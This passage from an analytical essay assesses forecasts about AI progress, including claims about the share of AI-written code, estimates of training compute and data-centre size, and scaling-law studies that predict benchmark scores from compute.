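|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI writes "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | 90% is "absolutely true", then only "on many teams" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | Nearer 50% of the lines that staff merge into shared code | Redwood Research |
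| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool |
| September 2026 | Over 90% of code contributions | Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 |

The two quotations from Amodei and the 50% estimate come from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that interviewed Anthropic staff. Redwood Research suggested that the share of code written by AI might be close to 90% if it included scripts that people run once and discard. Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's claim.

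Anthropic passed 90% between seven and eighteen months after the forecast, or after about ten months if Cherny was right. Amodei correctly predicted that the change was close, but his date was wrong even on the most generous reading. Redwood Research's estimate of nine to fifteen months fits the later reports better.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how useful AI is. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader objected that staff still check the code they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain. These two estimates are as far apart as METR's measurements and the survey of Anthropic's staff.

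Two of Amodei's forecasts are unresolved. In January 2026, according to Fortune, he said that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering. In the 2025 interview, he gave "70 or 80 percent" confidence that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do remotely. Unlike most executives' claims, this forecast has a stated probability and can be scored in March 2029.

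He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that progress over the previous three years had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". Over three years, a margin of two years either way would cover anything from one-third to five-thirds of the expected pace.

Executives have also been imprecise about inputs. At the launch of Stargate, Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, said that ten data centres were under construction, according to Data Center Dynamics. Two months later, Crusoe announced that it had just started work on the third to eighth buildings at Abilene, so only two could have been under construction when Ellison spoke, unless he was counting other sites.

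### The investors' scorecard

The State of AI Report allows a comparison of the same people's forecasts across topics. By its own breakdown, predictions made from 2018 to 2024 scored 38% on investment, 44% on hardware and 63% on research, with half credit for those that were partly correct.

Those labels don't match the distinction between inputs and capabilities. The research label, for example, includes a prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 graded forecasts, so readers can sort them again.

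Ten are input forecasts in the sense used here, meaning that they concern an amount invested in AI or the size of a model, its training data or its budget:

- **Hits:** a model with ten trillion parameters; a tenfold increase in training data; over $1 billion from a technology giant for an AI lab; $100 million for organisations working on AI alignment; $100 million for language start-ups.
- **Partial:** a $10 billion investment by a foreign state in an American lab.
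- **Misses:** the billion-dollar training run; a large DeepMind model that would learn from several kinds of data; a fall in investment in humanoid robots; $100 million for Chinese and European defence start-ups.

Nine concern how well AI would do at a stated kind of task:

- **Hits:** StarCraft; image recognition with transformers; superhuman play in complex games; image recognition with much smaller models; an open model that beats o1; an AI-written paper accepted at a conference or workshop; a Chinese model at the top of a major leaderboard.
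- **Partial:** a scientific discovery made by AI from start to finish.
- **Miss:** self-improving agents that far surpass earlier systems.

The other 50 cover subjects such as regulation, takeovers and consumer products. Because the boundaries are debatable, the table also shows two wider groups. One adds everything else the authors labelled investment or hardware, and the other adds six vaguer predictions of research breakthroughs or drug-trial results.

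| Group | Forecasts | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 55% |
| Inputs, wider group | 21 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 38% | 45% |
| Capabilities | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% | 83% |
| Capabilities, wider group | 15 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 67% | 70% |

The capability forecasts did better under both definitions, contrary to the usual claim. But the samples are so small that a gap as large as that between 50% and 78% would appear about a third of the time even if both kinds of forecast were equally likely to succeed.

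The authors also grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. They had predicted that a small image classifier would match a score of 90.88% with a tenth of the leading model's parameters, and they counted this as a hit when a Google model scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. They also counted a Microsoft demonstration of training at very large scale as the first ten-trillion-parameter model. If both were counted as misses, the hit rates would be 40% for inputs and 67% for capabilities.

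The two groups of forecasts may also differ in difficulty. Many of the input forecasts required a particular kind of investor to make a particular kind of deal within twelve months, which is harder to predict than total spending. Several capability forecasts required only one good result from anyone. The prediction of a billion-dollar training run shows how much the deadline matters. According to the paper, events later overtook that prediction, but it rightly still counts as a miss.

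### What the forecasters stood to gain

Executives' spending guidance is partly a statement of intent, so its accuracy is weak evidence that they can forecast. They also have reason to keep the figure modest, because a company's share price can fall the same day it announces more spending than investors want. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were alarmed by AI spending, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In the previous quarter, four of the five biggest spenders had spent more on operations and investment than their businesses brought in.

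Analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure were too low, which is consistent with the optimism about companies that they are often accused of. Capital expenditure is a cost, so an analyst who underestimates it will, other things being equal, overestimate the cash a company has left for its shareholders. The low forecasts could equally have come from a habit of assuming that booms fade.

Companies announcing projects have different incentives. They benefit from making a venture look large and certain while it still needs lenders, land and permits. Stargate's partners announced their $500 billion figure before choosing most of the sites.

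Executives risk even less when they forecast capability. Anthropic sells the product Amodei was describing, and Redwood Research points out that he gains if people believe AI is advancing quickly and his predictions are coming true. Redwood was more troubled by his calling the forecast "absolutely true" than by the forecast itself, and asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure with a definition. The company's securities filing is the closest it has come to doing so. The filing deserves more weight than an interview because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in one.

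## What is known about the largest training runs

Outsiders can follow a data centre's construction through satellite images and building permits, but developers keep most training runs secret. Forecasts of cluster size are therefore far easier to check than forecasts of training compute. Since late 2024, the two also seem to have grown at very different rates.

### Larger and larger sites

Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The trend is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, so the true doubling time could be between five and ten months.

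The table lists some of the record-holding sites. Its last column shows how long each would need, at 40% utilisation, to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4.

| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 145 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 72 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 48 |
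| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 31 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 21 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,100,000 | 13 |

Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, Abilene and two other sites would each hold about a million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, the size Aschenbrenner forecast for that year's largest cluster. He also expected the largest clusters to hold a rising share of the world's chips, but their share hasn't risen. The capacity of the largest site has grown at the same rate as Emberson's estimate of total capacity, and in March 2026 that site held about 3% of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

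The trend is also less steady than a doubling time suggests. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a few very large projects should bring the size of the largest site back to trend. Simply extending the trend would give a figure nearly three times too high for mid-2027.

A record-setting site isn't necessarily devoted to a single training run, and its owner may not be its user. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. A developer could also link several campuses for one run, but Epoch AI says this is uncommon and has seen it only in runs below the frontier.

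### Working out the size of GPT-4.5

Outsiders have to start from the hardware to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days of training. It based the number of chips on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another analyst's estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

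The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, that gives

63,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (122 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The estimate ranges from 0.9 × 10²⁶, with every input at its low end and 30% utilisation, to 7 × 10²⁶, with every input at its high end and 50% utilisation. Neither extreme is likely, but public information does not rule out either one.

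Epoch AI puts the rental price of an H100 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. At about $2.10, near the middle of that range, the run cost about $390 million, close to the usual figure of $400 million. The low and high estimates are $130 million and $1.2 billion.

### Similar runs on much bigger clusters

GPT-4.5's cluster was not much smaller than the largest site at the time. If later training runs had grown as fast as the largest site, they would have increased about sevenfold between September 2024 and March 2026.

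The largest known training run at most roughly doubled while the largest site grew several times over. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning improved a smaller model quickly, and it didn't want to take the time to scale up that stage while rivals were close. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about twice the central estimate for GPT-4.5. That seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's guess, in early 2026, that nobody had substantially exceeded GPT-4.5, but a factor of two is within the error of such estimates.

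Delay may explain some of this gap. GPT-4.5 came out about five months after its training run probably ended, so a model trained at the sites of early 2026 might not have appeared until the second half of the year. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up reinforcement learning. Checking that forecast requires an estimate of each model's compute, and there is much less public evidence about the models of 2026 than there was about GPT-4.5.

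### Where the rest of the compute goes

Final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, take a small part of a developer's compute. From press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. GPT-4.5's final run would have been about 8% of the research and development figure. Most of the rest paid for experiments, including trial runs that prepare for a large one. (The documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, so these figures are approximate too.)

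Like OpenAI, the Chinese company MiniMax used a small share of its research and development compute for final training runs, about 12% in 2025, excluding its Hailuo video models. Epoch AI gives that figure a 90% confidence range of 6% to 24%.

Total compute spending can therefore rise sharply even when the compute used in individual training runs does not. OpenAI's projected compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but its new flagship model in 2025 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

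### Anthropic's disclosure

In a rare first-hand disclosure on 4 December 2026, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that the total includes reinforcement learning.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource, because running experiments and generating synthetic training data use so much of it.

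No outsider can check the claim, and it suits Anthropic's policy goals. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and since June Anthropic has argued for lowering that threshold to 10²⁵. But the claim is specific and concerns Anthropic's own models, so the company would risk embarrassment if leaked figures later contradicted it.

In the statement, "most" refers to the number of models, so the largest ones could be well above the line. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's charts show three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the last two score higher on its index of general capability than any Claude model it has released.

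In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models on the forum LessWrong, wrote that he thinks Anthropic may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train each of its largest models, Fable and Mythos. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably also used more than that, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less.

Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. His figures fit another common method, which counts about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. (In models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those active parameters count.)

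| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

He estimates the model's size partly from its running cost, which he infers from Anthropic's prices and profit margins. A change in assumptions about things nobody outside the company could observe cut the estimate by a factor of four.

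Half of that reduction comes from a changed assumption about arithmetic. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit, but he now guesses that it used 16-bit. The same chips would therefore perform half as many FLOP in the same time. He also lowered his hardware estimate from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Few people who forecast training compute specify which arithmetic they mean.

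Nesov's guesses also show how quickly better methods can reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. Suppose Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods Anthropic found afterwards cut the required compute by a factor of three. Anthropic could then train an equally good model with 10²⁶ FLOP. I would treat all these numbers as one informed person's estimates, since he had to revise them as soon as Anthropic released an actual figure.

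### How rarely both numbers are known

Forecasting capability from compute requires models for which both are known. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) reviewed 62 prominent systems using public evidence up to 12 August 2026 and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

| | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
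|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Downloadable | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps are systematic. All the models in this sample with a METR horizon are closed, and their developers tend to keep compute secret. Most of the models with known compute are downloadable and have no horizon. None of the closed 2026 releases in the sample had a compute estimate. Costa chose the systems for his own analysis and warns that they aren't a census, so the proportions could differ in a wider sample.

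A line through seven points would not show how much of the improvement came from compute, because methods and data also changed. The horizons also changed scale when METR moved from version 1.0 of its test to version 1.1. Across the seven systems scored on both versions, a model with twice another's horizon on version 1.0 tended to have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on version 1.1. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch of this kind would take about 31 systems.

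### Counting the models above a threshold

Governments that regulate by training compute want to know how many models their rules will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts those numbers for the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

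One forecast projected the world's total AI compute, assigned part of it to training released models, and divided that part among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute.

The forecast has two years to run. If the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP grew at a steady percentage rate from 2 to 81, about ten would have passed that threshold by December 2026, or between 8 and 13 using the ends of the interval.

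Nobody outside the companies can say whether ten have. An observer who shared Nesov's estimate would have counted Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 among them before Anthropic's statement, but none of the four afterwards. It is also unclear what counts as one model. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, in which case they could be counted as one model or two.

The forecast's assumptions are easier to test than its total. Kumar and Manning assumed total compute would grow 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold (three-quarters) and a historical rate of 6.3-fold (one-quarter). Like Dean, they also assumed that 40% of compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026. GPT-4.5's final run took only about 6% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, and its other final runs that year were much smaller. If 40% is too high for the industry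 as a whole, the forecast is probably too high as well, unless the share was just as low in the years they used to set their starting level. Dean's forecast would contain the same mistake, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Kumar and Manning expected the number of training runs within a factor of ten of the largest to be steadier, at 14 to 16 a year. A regulator might prefer a relative threshold like this, but checking the forecast requires knowing the size of the largest run and of all the others.

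### Which forecasts can be graded

Undisclosed training runs can only make the true record larger, so a forecast far below a known run is certainly too low. A forecast that looks too high may still be right. The Metaculus professionals' median compute forecast for 2025 was one-seventeenth of the estimate for Grok 4, and it would still be too low if that estimate were ten times the real figure. Superforecasters expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and even the lowest figure for GPT-4.5 is nearly four times that. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 is within the range for GPT-4.5, so it may not have been too high.

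Dean's forecast of a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run by February 2026 was almost certainly too high. Showing this requires ruling out a secret run, which the data on sites help to do. New Carlisle, the largest site for much of the preceding eight months, could have supplied about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it had been used for nothing else from June 2025 to the end of that February, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer could have exceeded this limit by using 8-bit arithmetic or linking several campuses, but it would have had to devote almost all its compute to one model. OpenAI's accounts for 2024 show that a leading company was far from doing so.

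Forecasts close to the truth are the hardest to grade. Aschenbrenner's trend of half an order of magnitude a year reaches about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4, but a trend of 0.4 or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year would also have come within a factor of two. The evidence therefore can't distinguish 2.5-fold annual growth from fourfold, a difference that compounds to a factor of ten over five years.

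The range of forecasts that could be right is even wider for 2026. It runs from about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute used to train Grok 4, to nearly eight times as much, the 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP that 100 days on the whole of Colossus 2 would give.

More disclosure would help settle forecasts about training runs if it included the size of individual runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, which don't reveal the size of any one run. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators see internal data, but the evaluators would have to publish the run sizes.

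## Experiments on predicting ability from compute

Even if developers disclosed how much compute every training run used, a forecaster would still have to predict how capable each resulting model would be. Researchers can study this step on its own by training many small models of different sizes, using known amounts of compute, and checking whether patterns in the smaller ones hold for the larger ones.

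### Loss follows a formula

Pretraining loss is the easy part. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula, which dates from 2022:

loss = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant *e* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate *e*, *a*, *b*, α and β from small training runs.

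Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer with a hundred times the compute can train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data. If α and β are both about 0.3, this halves the part of the loss above *e*. If *e* is 1.7, a loss of 2.1 would fall to 1.9, and another hundredfold increase in compute would lower it only to 1.8.

The best-known test involved GPT-4. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much compute. Epoch AI found that compute for leading language models grew fivefold a year, and at that rate a ten-thousandfold increase takes almost six years.

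According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with about a thousandth of the compute. The average result followed a smooth curve, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. OpenAI published these forecasts together with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it made other forecasts that failed.

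A forecast of loss would be enough to predict ability if models with the same loss always had the same abilities, which is roughly true as long as the mix of training data stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with equal loss had similar abilities even when they differed in size, amount of training or architecture. But the relationship between loss and score varied widely between tasks, and a lower loss did not always mean a higher score.

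### From loss to a test score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the link between compute and scores weakens. They chose multiple-choice tests, where a score comes from a short series of calculations:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. This is the quantity behind pretraining loss.
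2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Count the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

The first two steps involve only the right answer, while the last two also depend on the wrong ones. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can matter for three models of increasing size answering a four-option question.

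| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.24, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.06, 0.04 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.22 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Right answer's share | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Result | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

Loss improves steadily from left to right. The medium model gives the right answer five times as much probability as the small model, but it gives one tempting wrong answer more probability than the right one, so it fails a question that the small model passes. Someone who knew only the first row, or only the loss, could not have predicted this failure.

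Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between compute and several measures of performance. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the measure also took the wrong options into account. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

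Switching to a smoother measure helped less than some researchers had hoped. The Brier score, which is calculated from the probabilities of all the options, did somewhat better than accuracy but did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the result changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so gains on some questions need not balance losses on others. They suggest forecasting the wrong answers' probabilities too, but these varied by many orders of magnitude between questions where the right answer had the same probability.

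The models in the study were also small. The largest runs used about 10²³ FLOP, or 1/200 of the compute estimated for GPT-4. And the correlations are for single questions, whereas forecasters usually try to predict an average over hundreds.

### Forecasting the score directly

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, found that averages are much more predictable. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted scores on twelve benchmarks with a formula that skips loss altogether:

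−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

*Q* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and *C* is its training compute. For multiple-choice tests, *Q* was first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln *Q*, for example, a model that starts at 25% will reach 50%, then 71%, then 84%. The same formula covers both the rapid rise in the middle of a benchmark and the slower gains near the top.

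They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, the error in the average score was only 0.7 points, even though results on individual questions were only weakly linked to compute. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues used compute to predict the loss on the right answers, then used that loss to predict a score. The average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute the larger error to mistakes in the first step, which the second step magnifies. Forecasts like Cotra's, which go from spending to chips, to effective compute and finally to ability, have more steps and much less data for each.

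A 6.7-fold increase in compute is a modest test, because the largest training runs grow that much in about 14 months at a rate of fivefold a year. The biggest model in the experiment used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, one five-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4.

The training recipe also stayed the same throughout. When Krajewski and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary web text alone, general question-answering still improved predictably, but scores on code and mathematics fell to roughly the level of guessing. They did not test reinforcement learning. They also left out results less than five points above chance, because these were too erratic to fit. Their method can therefore predict how fast a skill will improve after it appears, but not when it will appear.

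### The best models at each level of compute

In practice, forecasters have to make predictions about models from many developers, who train them in different ways. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of which had received further training after pretraining. Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently, so the paper estimated a score near the top of the range for each level of compute, which only 2% of models exceed.

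With 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in MATH and 42% on GPQA. The curve for each benchmark is S-shaped and rises more consistently than the scores of models that have only been pretrained. Among those models, a larger one often does worse than a smaller one.

To check whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, usually three months long. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The main exception was the hardest MATH problems, where newer models kept scoring above the curve without using more pretraining compute. The same happened to a lesser extent with following instructions.

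The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, but a flat line that ignores compute had an error of only 3.6. On a measure that also counts how far scores fall from the line, taking compute into account reduced the error by about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues compared new models only with older ones in the same range of compute, so they tested whether the relationship lasts for a few months, not whether it extends to larger models.

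The relationship changed most in mathematics, where developers have also had great success with reinforcement learning. Models with only pretraining were already close to the best achievable score on a broad test of knowledge but far below it on mathematics, which left much more room for later training to help.

### The acceleration of 2024

These experiments either hold the training recipe fixed or test predictions a few months ahead. In 2024, developers changed the recipe substantially when they began to rely more on reinforcement learning and to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

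To see what this did to progress, one needs a measure that covers several years, and most benchmarks become too easy before then. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale using the formula

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting 1,324 scores at once allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The calculation uses neither compute nor release dates, so any trend comes from the scores.

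The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scores about 126. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The record rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Extending the first line from that date would have produced a forecast about 12 points too low by the end of 2025, half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

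METR's time horizons also accelerated, by about 40% from October 2024. Neither figure is precise. Epoch AI's analysis uses only 17 record-setting models, and its 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration with an earlier version of the index, but their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

Epoch AI's range for the start of the acceleration is also odd, because it ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The method may have caused this. It required the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in scores would move their meeting point to before the jump.

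Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted the performance of later models. On three of the measures, the best forecast came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish how fast progress will be from here.

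The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easier to apply. Forecasting a score therefore requires predicting which skills developers will choose to train, and scaling laws for pretraining do not include that choice.

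### The loss curves of late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nearly all of that progress must have come from training after pretraining and from letting models reason for longer.

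The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain measured the faster decline at 0.156 a year, which means that perplexity fell by about 14% a year, compared with 2% before. In late 2025, before the change, forecasters could easily have concluded, wrongly, that loss had little to do with OpenAI's progress.

The shape of the curve could be partly an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more on code, which would lower their loss on a codebase in particular. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether it corrected the figures for this. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the overall pattern.

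In December, Anthropic published its own curve, which also falls over time. Each company measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage notes. The same report lists Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 show a similar pattern.

Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But it doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, which have become very large. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated their size for models that anyone can download. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then predicted each reasoning model's index score from that perplexity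 and the release date.

At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half their progress (52%, 95% range 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. The result was similar for code, web pages and other text, which is some evidence against Ord's objection.

Ivanov warns that the proportion may differ for closed models. The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including any training on the output of stronger models. Still, even an exact forecast of these models' loss would have left about half of their progress unpredicted.

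Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz). OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 came close to such a prediction, but it covered only one benchmark and a model built much like the smaller models.

### One acceleration or several

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that each lab accelerated once, at different times. If so, a line through the best models from all labs could make these one-off changes look like a lasting increase in the whole field's speed.

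Epoch AI's scores fit this argument loosely.

| Developer | Models compared | Period | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 – May 2024 | 2.5 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1 | May – December 2024 | 14.0 | 23 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.2 | December 2024 – December 2025 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 – June 2024 | 10.8 | 11 |
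| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 – February 2025 | 11.6 | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | February – November 2025 | 8.3 | 11 |

OpenAI's progress was slow, then very fast, then moderate. Anthropic's was steadier, with a smaller burst that ended two months later. But these rates depend on which models are chosen, and the older scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's score of 126, for example, could be anywhere from 115 to 133.

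The date of an acceleration also depends on the measure. OpenAI's fastest gains on the index came in 2024, but its pretraining loss began to fall faster only in February 2026. A forecaster who treats the 2024 gains as a one-off will expect slower progress afterwards than one who treats them as a new trend, and a short series of scores isn't enough to tell which forecaster is right.

### Algorithmic progress at different scales

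Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate algorithmic progress. First they needed to know how much capability extra compute buys when the recipe stays the same. They took this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which includes several sizes built in the same way. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the progress of the best models and asked how much more compute would have produced the remainder:

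yearly gain = e^(Δ*b*/*k*)

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, Δ*b* is the yearly improvement that compute doesn't explain, and *k* is the effect of compute. Δ*b* averages 0.297 and *k* averages 0.168, so the gain is about sixfold a year. That is about twice the rate of 3.0 used earlier to check Cotra's model, and far above the 1.3 she assumed.

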